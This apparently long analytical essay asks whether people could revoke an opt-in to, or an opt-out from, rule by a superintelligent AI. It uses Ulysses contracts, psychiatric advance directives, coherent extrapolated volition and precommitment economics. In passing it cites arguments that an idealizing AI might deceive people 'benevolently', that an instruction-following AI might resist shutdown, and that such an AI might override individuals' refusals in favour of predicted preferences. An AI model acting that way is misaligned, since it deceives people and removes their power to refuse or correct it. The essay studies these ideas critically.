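# Ulysses Contracts and Advance Directives as Models for Opting Out of AI Governance

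## Ulysses contracts, advance directives and the AI opt-out

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement by which a person restricts their own future choices because they expect to choose badly. The general practice is called precommitment. Ulysses contracts are best known in psychiatry, where someone with recurring mania may, while well, ask doctors to treat them during the next episode even if they refuse treatment then. Such a request is one kind of advance directive, which is an instruction people give about their treatment in case they later become unable to decide.

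The same problem could arise if an AI far more capable than any human governed important parts of people's lives, and each person could refuse its rule (an opt-out) or accept it (an opt-in), either entirely or in a single domain such as health or money. A person might want to reverse either choice, whether a week or twenty years later. Revocation means cancelling the earlier choice, and the assessor is whoever decides whether to honour a request to do so. The question here is whether people should be allowed to revoke their choice, not whether doing so would be practical. Nobody has yet had to rule on such a request, but patients, doctors and lawyers have argued since the early 1980s about when an earlier decision should outrank a later one, and their arguments are the closest thing to a precedent.

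### The story in Homer

In Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's 1919 translation), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek), who is on his way home from Troy, about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and row past. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should tie him hand and foot to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. Ulysses could plug his own ears too, but he chooses to listen, and he explains the plan to the crew before they reach the island.

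The Sirens claim to know everything that happens on earth and promise that whoever listens goes home wiser. Ulysses signals to the crew with his brows to free him, but two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot of the song, the crew take the wax out of their ears and untie him.

Ulysses' case is an easy example of self-binding. He learns of the danger beforehand from someone who knows it well. The binding is brief, and everyone knows in advance that it will end once the ship has passed the island. The crew can see the ship's position for themselves, so they need not take Ulysses' word for anything. They can hear neither the song nor Ulysses, so they are not under the influence that changed his mind and never have to judge his arguments.

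A choice about AI rule could lack all of these advantages. No one has lived under AI rule, so no one can describe it from experience. The choice might last a lifetime, with no point at which the temptation to reverse it ends, and the assessor might be under the same influence as the person asking to be released.

### Living wills, crisis plans and self-binding directives

Medical directives depend on decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may be able to choose lunch but not to decide about surgery, and may lose capacity in March and regain it in April. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe how capacity usually disappears as a manic episode builds and returns as the episode ends. Manic patients can often still reason.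 They may argue fluently but have no sense of being ill, or understand the risks in the abstract but be unable to apply them to their own situation. Gergel and Owen distinguish decision-making capacity from legal capacity, by which they mean a person's standing to hold rights on an equal basis with others, and argue that legal capacity does not fluctuate.

The best-known advance directive is the living will, in which a person states which treatments they would want or refuse if they later became unable to decide, typically near the end of life. All fifty American states have statutes on advance directives, and according to *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* the decisions in them are generally binding. The person can also appoint an agent to decide for them. In English law, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors, although compulsory powers under mental health law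 can override it. An advance request for treatment only informs doctors' decisions.

A psychiatric advance directive applies the idea to a future mental health crisis. The patient can write and sign it alone, though American statutes typically require two witnesses. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, collected studies of what people put in these documents. In one set of 106 directives, 81% consented to particular drugs and 64% refused particular drugs. Some people named a preferred hospital, appointed a substitute decision-maker or made arrangements for pets. People mostly used the directives to choose between treatments. None of the 402 directives in these studies refused all psychiatric treatment, although this had been a common fear among clinicians.

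A joint crisis plan is a document that the patient and the treatment team negotiate, write and sign together, originally with a neutral facilitator in the room. If the patient wants to refuse all medication and the psychiatrist objects, the facilitator tries to find out which drugs or doses the patient minds most, so that the two can agree on a narrower refusal. The plan usually has no legal force.

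The self-binding directive is the psychiatric version of the Ulysses contract. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, distinguish it from other psychiatric documents because the patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances for which they gave it. Gergel and Owen describe P, a former electrician with about twenty hospital admissions, who wanted such a directive. His doctors tended to wait until a manic episode had done serious damage. P wanted them to admit him by force at the early signs, such as fast speech and irritability, "even if I seem to still have some control".

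| Document | Who makes it | What it can contain | Revocation during the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living will | The person, often before witnesses | Refusals of treatment, wishes about treatment, sometimes an appointed agent | Possible while the person has capacity; after that, laws differ |
| Psychiatric advance directive | The person, alone or with help | Consent to some treatments, refusal of others, a choice of hospital, an appointed agent | Laws differ; some require capacity, a few let the patient keep the power to revoke without it |
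| Joint crisis plan | The person and the treatment team, who both sign | An agreed plan for the crisis, including refusals | Generally yes |
| Self-binding directive | The person and the treatment team, who both sign | Advance consent to involuntary admission and treatment under stated conditions | No |

Writers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *Whose voice is heard?* (Quenum, 2026) notes that some count joint crisis plans as psychiatric advance directives and others keep them separate. The distinction that Potthoff and colleagues base on revocation is also not always clear in practice, since some laws stop patients who lack capacity from withdrawing even an ordinary directive. Advance consent to force identifies a self-binding directive more reliably. Self-binding directives are not always legally binding. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*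 (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared three jurisdictions and found that only the Netherlands had explicit legal provisions for them. *Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) explains that patients in England bind themselves in a personal sense, and the officials who decide on detention treat the document as a request that they should weigh.

Writers also disagree about whether a self-binding directive may override the refusal of someone who still has capacity. Gergel and Owen hold that such a person must be free to revoke the directive. Under their capacity-sensitive model, the early signs that P listed would trigger an assessment, and compulsory treatment would follow only if the assessment found that he had lost capacity. On the rival reading, a Ulysses contract is meant to stand even against a competent refusal. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients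 with borderline personality disorder* describes the contracts this way, as agreements that others will enforce when the patient is most likely still legally competent. In mania the two readings often lead to the same result, because most patients whose episode is severe enough have lost capacity anyway. The results differ sharply when the later refusal has nothing to do with illness.

### Rule by a superintelligence

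Superintelligent governance means rule over important parts of people's lives by an AI far more capable than any human. It need not be a world government. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, specifies a mild version in which the AI holds one defined role, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. National and local institutions keep every power they have not handed over, and human bodies can suspend or dissolve the role and must reauthorize it at intervals. These controls belong to institutions, and Rost's conditions include no way for one citizen to leave while the neighbours stay, which is what an opt-out would require.

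An AI in such a position would need some standard for what is good for people. One candidate is their idealized values, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. A man who orders fish stew without knowing that it contains the shellfish he is allergic to wants the stew, but he wouldn't if he knew. That case is easy because he would agree as soon as the waiter told him. It is much harder to say whether someone would still want their career or their religion after a century of careful thought. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI act on the idealized values that humanity would largely agree on. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces his wording, which refers to the choices people would make if they "knew more, thought faster" and had come closer to being who they wish they were.

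Predicting what someone would want is different from having their permission. A person may refuse to be governed by an AI that predicts, perhaps correctly, that they would have agreed on reflection.

The main reason to accept rule by AI is that it might govern better. Rost regards this as the strongest case for AI governance, because if institutions earn their authority by producing just outcomes, a demonstrably superior decision-maker has some claim to it. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Rost also considers, supports the same conclusion. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, much as a patient can sensibly follow a good doctor without understanding the pharmacology. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers a related argument, that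 majority voting is a crude way to find out what people want and that a sophisticated AI process might do it better. The paper replies that political legitimacy rests on informed consent, which people cannot give to a process whose workings they can hardly interpret.

Someone could accept that the AI would govern well and still refuse to be governed by it. Rost draws on the political philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to command. Rost also draws on Philip Pettit, for whom people are unfree whenever another agent has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that agent is kind and never uses that power. Ordinary people might have no way to check a superintelligent ruler, since they could not follow its reasoning even with full access to it.

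Two further objections concern idealized values. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if the system that governs people partly produces their preferences, then satisfying those preferences shapes people instead of serving them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that idealizing is itself dangerous, because an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve of some benevolent deception.

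These arguments concern a case that no one has observed, and thoughtful people could take either side. They could also change their minds without being ill, so the medical comparison starts to fit less well here.

### Binding and revocable choices

A binding opt-in for health, for example, puts the AI in charge of a person's medical care and keeps it there even if they later ask to leave. A revocable opt-in lets them leave on request. A binding opt-out keeps the AI out of their care even if they later ask for it. A revocable opt-out lasts until they change their mind.

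Ordinary medicine almost always uses the revocable forms. A competent patient may stop taking drugs they agreed to take, or ask for an operation they previously refused. The binding forms are exceptions in medicine and would need special justification in AI governance too.

A self-binding directive resembles a binding opt-in. In each, a person consents and later refuses, and others act on the earlier consent. Both require somebody to keep the person in an arrangement they are trying to leave.

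An advance refusal of treatment resembles the binding opt-out because the earlier refusal still governs what others may do. The match is looser, though, because most advance refusals take effect when the patient is unconscious or can no longer express a view, so nobody is asking for the treatment. A binding opt-out would matter mainly when somebody *was* asking for what it ruled out. It would be enforced by withholding something from the person, with no need to detain them. Withholding would be harsh if the AI controlled the only cure for a disease, even though it may seem gentler than detention. The English preference for advance refusals over advance requests fits the intuition that withholding is gentler.

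Homer's story complicates the pairing, because the ropes keep Ulysses away from the thing that lures him, whereas a self-binding directive hands P over to his doctors. Anyone who thinks of the AI as the Siren will therefore see the binding opt-out as the mast, since it keeps them out however much they later beg to be let in. Someone who fears their own later panic or stubbornness will see the binding opt-in as the mast. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses the story to argue that designers of AI systems should not honour every future request to revise a system's values, because refusing protects agency when the environment has predictably captured whoever makes the request. That principle supports binding in either direction, but it can't be used to determine whether the earlier or the later choice was the captured one.

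### A passing change or a lasting one

Suppose two neighbours signed binding opt-outs ten years ago and both now ask, perhaps in identical words, to come under the AI's rule. One has had a terrible month with a sick child and would return to her old view by spring. The other has spent years watching how his friends live under the AI and has slowly given up the beliefs that made him refuse, so his change of mind is lasting.

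An assessor can protect her from a choice she will regret by enforcing both opt-outs, but that also holds him to convictions he has abandoned. Granting both requests respects his change of mind but leaves her without that protection. This is the central conflict in any rule about revocation, and it is just as serious for people who opted in and want to leave.

Psychiatry has its own version of this conflict, which Stephenson and colleagues describe as a clash between negative liberty (being able to do what one wants at a given moment without interference) and long-term autonomy (being able to live by one's own plans). Supporters of self-binding directives favour long-term autonomy. They rely on precedent autonomy, the authority of a person's earlier competent choices over what happens to them later. The 2019 article by Scholten and colleagues similarly defines autonomy as shaping one's life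 by one's own conception of the good. That definition supports binding P but counts against binding the second neighbour, because his conception of the good has changed.

Psychiatrists can also usually tell which kind of change they are seeing, because mania takes away capacity and the patient can say after the episode which view they stand by. Neither neighbour has lost capacity, so the test that makes self-binding defensible in psychiatry does not distinguish between them. If their opt-outs were capacity-sensitive, the assessor would have to release both, and the woman who wanted protection from a bad month would get none. If the opt-outs held regardless of capacity, both would stay out, and the assessor would be overruling a competent man about how he wishes to live.

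Very little published work deals with the AI case. Rost observes that no established literature directly addresses even a bounded governing role for a superintelligence, let alone one person's exit from it. Chang binds the values of AI systems, and the forum post *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI* proposes that humanity as a whole commit to limits on AI development. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) comes closer by describing an "autonomy trap", in which people who agree to the use of their data for training AI help build systems that may later narrow their own options. The paper is about data, but a binding opt-in to AI rule could have the same effect on a far larger scale. *There's a question nobody seems to be asking directly*, a private individual's draft agreement with a future superintelligence, includes emergency powers that expire automatically and a clause against permanent confinement.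 No one appears to have examined in detail how self-binding directives could serve as a model for a person's choice for or against AI rule. Research on these directives comes from patients and clinics, so applying it to superintelligent governance is inference by analogy.

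## What refusal means under an AI that acts on idealized values

When a patient refuses an operation, doctors have one answer to deal with, but an AI that acts on idealized values would have several. It would have the person's answer today, perhaps a prediction of their answer in twenty years, and an estimate of what they would say if they knew more and thought longer. If a woman refuses AI rule and the AI calculates that her idealized self accepts it, someone has to decide which answer counts before anyone can ask whether she may take it back.

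Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the fullest source on this. It is about humanity as a whole, so readers have to infer most of what it implies for one person who wants to opt out. Yudkowsky also treated the idea as provisional and said he might abandon it within a year.

### Spoken and calculated refusals

Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred who asks for box A, although the diamond he wants is in box B. A friend can safely correct the mistake. But if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, other human beings should respect his choice, because people guess badly at what others would want and are too fond of running others' lives in the name of helping them.

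The same rule does not apply to the AI. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred. He concludes that something as powerful as a genie needs different precautions. Under CEV, a spoken refusal is one piece of evidence about what the person wants.

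The rest of the evidence comes from extrapolations, which Yudkowsky sorts by distance. A person would accept a short-distance conclusion once someone explained it, would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Approval loses weight with distance much faster than objection does. If people's remote idealized selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI should not fill present lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. In general, it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to cause it, and a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one among 60%.

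The "no" that the AI listens for can be an idealized self's objection to what the living person is asking for. If the woman asks to leave the AI's medical care, but her idealized self would predictably regret leaving, the AI's careful listening works against her attempt to opt out. An advance refusal of treatment, by contrast, is something the patient actually said or wrote.

She also could not count on the AI having this rule at all. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the starting design should not contain steps that people cannot undo. Requiring broad agreement for every change is such a step, since people would need broad agreement to remove the requirement. He moved the rules about yes and no to a list of features that humanity might choose later, and would keep them in the starting design only if they did not make it hard to change in this way.

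### The escape hatch

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be robust to its designers' mistakes. If people's idealized selves would reject a system that runs on idealized wishes, the AI replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down in an orderly way. He calls this an escape hatch and thinks it follows from the design without any added clause. Under a similar provision for regret, the rules change if people scream, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

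The essay's escape hatch is for humanity as a whole. Each person's idealized self contributes to the decision along with billions of others, and if the collective decision is to keep the hatch shut, it stays shut even for someone whose idealized self wanted it open. The essay describes no smaller hatch for an individual or for a single domain such as health. If a person screams in protest today, that immediate decision counts for something in the calculation, but a future self's predictable horror may outweigh it.

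The rule about later screams is nearly the reverse of a Ulysses contract. Ulysses and P, the former electrician, both asked others to ignore protests that they foresaw. Yudkowsky's rule treats a foreseeable protest as a reason to change the arrangement beforehand, so anyone who applied it literally would never have tied Ulysses up. Yudkowsky was probably thinking of protests by people who have learned something new. He makes a comparison with slavery, in that people may later look back with the same horror on some practice that seems normal today. Ulysses learned nothing from the song that should have changed the crew's orders, but the rule as written does not distinguish his kind of protest from the other.

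Yudkowsky expected people's spoken decisions to gain authority over time. As people become wiser and better informed, their decisions should come closer to what their idealized selves want, and eventually their direct votes could take over. This resembles a capacity test, in that a person's own word becomes decisive once they are competent enough. But a patient can pass a capacity test and still make choices that the doctors think foolish. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, people qualify when their decisions no longer diverge much from their idealized wishes. A woman who kept refusing what her idealized self accepted would therefore look unready to have the final word. In the essay, Yudkowsky doesn't say who would tell her when she had qualified. Presumably the AI would, since only it can make the comparison.

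She would not get an explanation either. Yudkowsky holds that CEV has no moral authority and that nobody need change their opinions to fit it. But he guesses that an AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies and not consult their idealized selves for answers. He wants a CEV that will "shut up and help". People would keep complete freedom of opinion but lack the information they need to refuse sensibly, such as why the AI expects them to eventually agree.

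### The Last Judge

Before switching on such an AI, its programmers might want to look at the future it would produce. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be outraged that federal law had ended slavery in every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. With a veto, they could have blocked changes that most people now take for granted. He is sure that something about life after superintelligence would horrify people today, however well things went.

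Refusing to preview the outcome is also dangerous. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, imagines ancient Greeks who build an AI to act on their CEV. If they preview the result, they may reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle, they may miss a design error that turns their world into paperclips.

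Yudkowsky considers a compromise called the Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. A judge who could send back corrections could shape the future to their own taste. The programmers face the same limit, so they may stop the process but not steer it. To keep any other information from reaching the programmers, Arbital suggests the extreme measure of putting the volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

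Here the present self finally decides, but one person decides for everybody. If the judge refuses (0), humanity is no worse off than before and the programmers can try again, although Yudkowsky would call them incompetent if they needed more than three attempts. If the judge approves (1), the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge therefore cannot approve the AI on a trial basis, the way a patient can agree to try a new drug.

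Arbital describes a further check, in which the idealized selves of the project's contributors vote for or against the CEV of everyone on Earth. If they reject it, the AI recalculates without those parts of people's idealized selves that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors' idealized selves then vote again, and a second rejection shuts the AI down safely. Nobody outside the project votes either time. People whose idealized selves the AI discards lose their influence over it but still have to live under it. Neither the essay nor the article has a procedure for a person who asks to leave the calculation or the AI's rule.

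The judge could also be an idealized self. Cederborg (2023), who analyses proposed goals for AI on the forum LessWrong, examines this version in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. In the example, the designers try to idealize a man called Steve but are mistaken about what a human mind is. The process starts from Steve's neurons but produces a mind that is not quite his. This mind is clever enough to see what has happened. Since it did not come from a human being, it feels that it should not veto a human project, and it lets a terrible AI through. Steve does not understand the danger, so he would not stop the launch himself. The AI has no reason to object, because the flawed process helped define its goal.

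Cederborg points out that asking a properly idealized Steve whether the process was right would be circular, because some process has to define who the idealized Steve is. Requiring the resulting mind to approve of the process does not help much, since this favours minds that will approve of anything that produces them. The story about Steve's neurons is contrived, and Cederborg uses it only to argue against relying on such a judge, not against having one. The circularity is harder to get around, and it affects any rule that lets an AI override a refusal because the person's idealized self consents. P can read his directive between episodes and say whether it still reflects his wishes, but he could not check an idealized self in that way, because he will never become it.

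### From a collective start to an individual one

An AI could instead follow each person's idealized wishes separately. Yudkowsky accepts this as a possible final arrangement but not as a starting point. If the AI starts with humanity's combined wishes, it can later switch to an individual system if those wishes favor one. If it starts with an individual system, each person's wishes govern only that person's part. Nobody can then rewrite the rules about who counts as an individual or how individuals may affect each other, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. He calls the switch from collective to individual a one-way hatch, and says he would advocate starting with the individual system if the hatch worked in the other direction.

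A six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult, since that expectation comes from genes and parents. An AI that served only the baby's own idealized wishes might therefore steer it away from growing up as a human being. Yudkowsky suspects that most people would want to prevent this, but an AI that served each person's wishes separately could not take their view into account.

This is a good argument for keeping humanity's options open, but it does much less for someone who wants to leave. That person can leave only if humanity's combined idealized wishes allow it, which may never happen. Even if humanity can reverse the system, each person in it may still be subject to an opt-in that they never gave and cannot revoke.

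A reader named Christian Rovner raised something like this, and Yudkowsky printed the exchange. Yudkowsky had called it a real possibility that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and this made Rovner uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, so the belief may lose if most idealized people do not share it. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him. Rovner said he wanted it to have power only over the minority themselves. Yudkowsky answered that this was the individual system again. When Rovner protested that libertarianism is about *not* imposing one's will on others, Yudkowsky invited him to go one step further and not impose his libertarianism on humankind.

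The reply works against Rovner's individual system, which everyone would have to live in. It does not really answer the smaller request that people who object to the AI be allowed to leave while the rest stay. Yudkowsky could still say that a guaranteed exit is a right the programmers chose for everybody. He doubts their ability to choose well, and expects that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. Leaving may also affect others, for instance when parents take their children with them. He concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion, and he offers moral caution and the Last Judge as safeguards against that risk. He also tells Rovner, "You can refuse to participate", but he is discussing the programmers' power there. He seems to mean that people may decline to help build the AI, which would not exempt them from it.

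Yudkowsky guesses that whatever system succeeds CEV will have a bill of rights. It might bind every later system too, "forever, even if we change our minds later". He leaves it out of the starting design because he does not think he is wise enough to write it. If it did bind every later system, it would be a Ulysses contract for the whole species, but with no planned end and no one with the authority to release anyone from it. Humanity's idealized wishes in the AI's first moments would bind people who did not yet exist. This is in tension with his objection to one-way steps, though he objected to programmers taking them, and here humanity would.

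He does not list the rights, so it is unclear whether they would include a right to leave. If they did, making that right permanent would help people who change their minds, because the AI could not take it away and each person could still reverse their own choice. A permanent rule against leaving would instead hold everyone to their initial position.

### Preferences about other people

Someone who refuses AI rule may also have reason to fear what other people want the AI to do to them. Arbital describes a version of CEV that handles disagreement by having delegates for people's idealized selves bargain over what the AI should do. It uses a parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested for resolving uncertainty between moral theories. In Bostrom's proposal, delegates bargain as if each had some chance of becoming dictator, which makes a majority take a minority seriously.

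Cederborg noticed that this arrangement rewards malice. In Arbital's example, 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good (+1 for heaven, −100 for hell and 0 for nothing). If everyone outside the 1% would create heaven for everybody, a randomly chosen dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to an ordinary person, slightly worse than nothing. That person's delegate does better by giving the malicious 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to create hell.

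In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. He kept CEV as an ideal but doubted that unenhanced humans should try to build it.

The flaw matters for consent as well as fairness. An ordinary person's delegate in this parliament represents them perfectly and still accepts terms the person would find appalling, because refusing would be worse. So even a flawless idealized self offers little protection if it has to consent under threat.

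Cederborg's proposed fix limits which preferences the AI may take into account. A preference about Steve would count only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. A fanatic's wish to see Steve suffer meets neither condition, so the AI would exclude it before the bargaining begins, which also removes the threat.

This gives one person's "no" more independent force than anything in the 2004 essay, but the condition does not specify which Steve has to approve. If it is the idealized Steve, the circularity returns. If it is Steve as he is now, he may have to judge millions of preferences he has never heard of. The condition also does not specify whether he can withdraw his approval later. His approval is unnecessary where someone is concerned for his well-being. If his sister sincerely wants him under the AI's medical care for his own good,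 her preference counts even if he objects. The condition therefore excludes cruel preferences but allows those based on the kind of reason doctors give for compulsory treatment.

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, extends the argument to every AI that does what a group wants. Dropping the random dictator does not solve the problem, because a solid 51% majority that mildly wants to hurt the other 49% could then do so. Cederborg argues that any safe design must give each person meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them, and that no AI that does what a group wants can do this.

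The proof concerns a man called Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly, nobody has any view about autonomy as such, and the AI can alter Dave without side effects. No AI can both do what the group wants, which requires altering Dave, and give him meaningful influence over preferences about himself, which requires leaving him alone.

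The proof is valid given its assumptions, but they exclude other people's respect for Dave's autonomy, which is the thing most likely to save him. Real people might decide on reflection to leave him alone, and Cederborg accepts that the two kinds of AI will often act alike. The disagreement is over whether Dave's safety should depend on everyone else deciding to leave him alone. Rovner and Yudkowsky disagreed about much the same thing two decades earlier.

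Dave's present self is the one refusing, but the refusal is partly about the future, since he wants to stay as he is. The example does not cover what should happen if he later comes to hate the habit and asks the AI to remove it. This kind of influence also differs from an opt-out, because Dave could have it and still live under the AI. Someone who had opted out might want it too, since leaving the AI's rule would be little comfort if the AI still wanted something done to them.

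In a reply to the 2025 post, Seth Herd argued that developers will probably build an AI that follows instructions rather than one that serves everyone's values, and that they would rather have it serve their own goals than everybody's. Cederborg answered that an obedient AI could come first and a CEV-like one later, an order Arbital also recommends. Herd also argued that an AI that follows instructions must rank new ones above old ones, since otherwise it would avoid hearing anything that might interrupt its earlier tasks. Every instruction would then be revocable, and an AI in the crew's place would untie Ulysses as soon as he asked. Herd worried that such an AI would also resist being switched off, because it could not hear new instructions afterwards.

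Another discussion under the same post concerned a much stronger kind of refusal, in which the parliament could consider only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be with no AI. This would in effect give everyone a veto. Cederborg thinks no such outcome exists for billions of people. Suppose Bob believes that heretics deserve punishment, and would rather have no AI than let one that spares them decide the fate of the world. One Bob and one heretic who objects to punishment are enough to rule out every option.

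A commenter replied that people like Bob might accept a bargain. For example, nine heretics and one fanatic might divide twenty cakes, where the fanatic wants cake but resents every cake a heretic gets. If the fanatic gets eleven and each heretic gets one, the fanatic is ahead by 11 − 9 = 2, each heretic is ahead by 1, and nobody is tortured. The commenter still saw about a 20% chance that no outcome would satisfy everyone. Cederborg answered that Bob's objection is a moral principle, which no amount of cake can offset. Cederborg is right if even one such person in eight billion would keep that principle after idealization.

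Opting out requires far less than giving everyone a veto over the whole arrangement. A person who opts out needs a veto only over what the AI does to them, but Bob wants one over how it treats the heretics. Cederborg's condition on preferences about other people is meant to separate the two. But Bob could say that his preference is about what sort of AI should rule the world, not about any particular heretic, and the condition includes no test for deciding whom a preference is about.

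## Deciding whether to bind oneself at all

Someone whose veto the AI respects must still decide whether to keep the veto revocable or make it binding. Binding takes away options they may later want, so it makes sense only if they have some reason to expect their later choice to be worse than their present one. Since the 1950s, economists have studied when people have such a reason, mostly with examples from saving, dieting and smoking.

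### Why people abandon good plans

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) begins with Ulysses' order to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Strotz asks whether a person who makes the best possible plan today will still follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Usually they won't, because people give less weight to distant pleasures, and every pleasure gets closer as time passes. Only someone who discounts the future at a constant rate will still want to follow the plan. For that person, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the old plan still looks best. Strotz supposed that most people start life overvaluing immediate pleasures, which is why they often resolve to save but put off starting.

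Economists call such reversals dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025) also applies the term to people who plan which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold.

Present bias is a simple way to express the pattern Strotz had in mind. A person with this bias values a series of good and bad things as

V = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

where u₀ is what they get now, u₁ is what they get tomorrow, and so on. β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks everything later than now by the same proportion. A β of 1 means no bias.

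Suppose giving in to a temptation brings pleasure worth 10 immediately and harm worth 15 a day later, and present bias multiplies the value of anything in the future by β = 0.6. A week beforehand, both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so the person values giving in at 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3 and would refuse. When the moment comes, the bias shrinks only the harm, so the value rises to 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1. The person gives in, although nobody has misled them and they have learned nothing new.

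The same arithmetic limits how much present bias can explain. With β at 0.6, the person gives in only if the later loss is below 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 16.7. A loss of 40 would deter them even at the moment of temptation, provided they foresaw it. Someone who fears losing something enormous by leaving the AI's care, or by entering it, must therefore fear more than a single moment of present bias. They might expect to panic, to misjudge the loss, or to face a small temptation every day.

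Strotz describes two ways to deal with a foreseeable weakness. The first is to precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for changing course later. Strotz did this by taking his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest he gave up. The second is consistent planning, which means rejecting any plan one knows one will not follow and choosing the best of the rest. A man who expects to tire of AI rule within a year could sign a binding opt-in, or accept only as much AI rule as he thinks he will go on wanting.

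The political theorist Jon Elster gives a wider list of motives in *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). People also bind themselves against passion and against changes in their preferences. They remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or keep themselves from finding out that they exist. Binding oneself against present bias is the easiest to defend, because a person who gives in usually regrets it by the next day. Someone who binds himself against a change in his preferences may never regret the change, like the neighbour who slowly lost his reasons for opting out.

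The economist Thomas Schelling suggested treating a person, for some purposes, as a sequence of conflicting selves. On this view, a dieter who throws out the biscuits and goes looking for them at midnight is like two parties to a dispute, and anyone asked to help has to side with one of them. Schelling's essay *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) also opens with the Sirens, and he continued the subject in a set of lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982).

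The theory doesn't determine which side to take. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the oldest divides the income and then dies, and the next oldest takes over. The brother in charge can put the money into an irrevocable trust, or he can be extra generous to his favourites while he still has the power. Coming first gives him control over the others' money, but it doesn't obviously make him wiser than they are. Strotz thought the ethical questions here were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

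As a rule of thumb, Strotz would let a person bind himself as long as the binding did not begin for a couple of years. He reasoned that a person is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide money between himself in 1960 and himself in 1970. He worried about decisions that bring immediate satisfaction and leave the drawbacks for later. He noted that the US Army customarily gave volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted. An AI that offered someone a large sum of money today in return for a lifelong opt-in would be using the same kind of enticement.

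### The cost of closing off options

Strotz was puzzled that people don't precommit more often. His explanation was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

To add this uncertainty to the earlier example, suppose there is a chance q that new information arrives before the moment of choice and cuts the cost from 15 to 5. Giving in would then bring a net gain of 5, which a person who had bound themselves would miss. If no such information arrives, binding saves them from a net loss of 5. Binding is therefore worthwhile only if 5 × (1 − q) is greater than 5 × q, which means q must be below one half. Because the person decides whether to bind themselves in advance, β shrinks the gain and the loss equally and does not affect the answer.

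In a third arrangement, others hold the person to the plan but release them if shown proof that the cost has fallen. The table gives the average result of each arrangement before discounting.

| Chance (q) that the cost falls to 5 | No binding | Full binding | Binding with release on proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 0.9 | +4 | 0 | +4.5 |

Release on proof is always the best of the three, but it requires that someone else can check that the cost has fallen, because a person who wants to give in has a motive to say it has.

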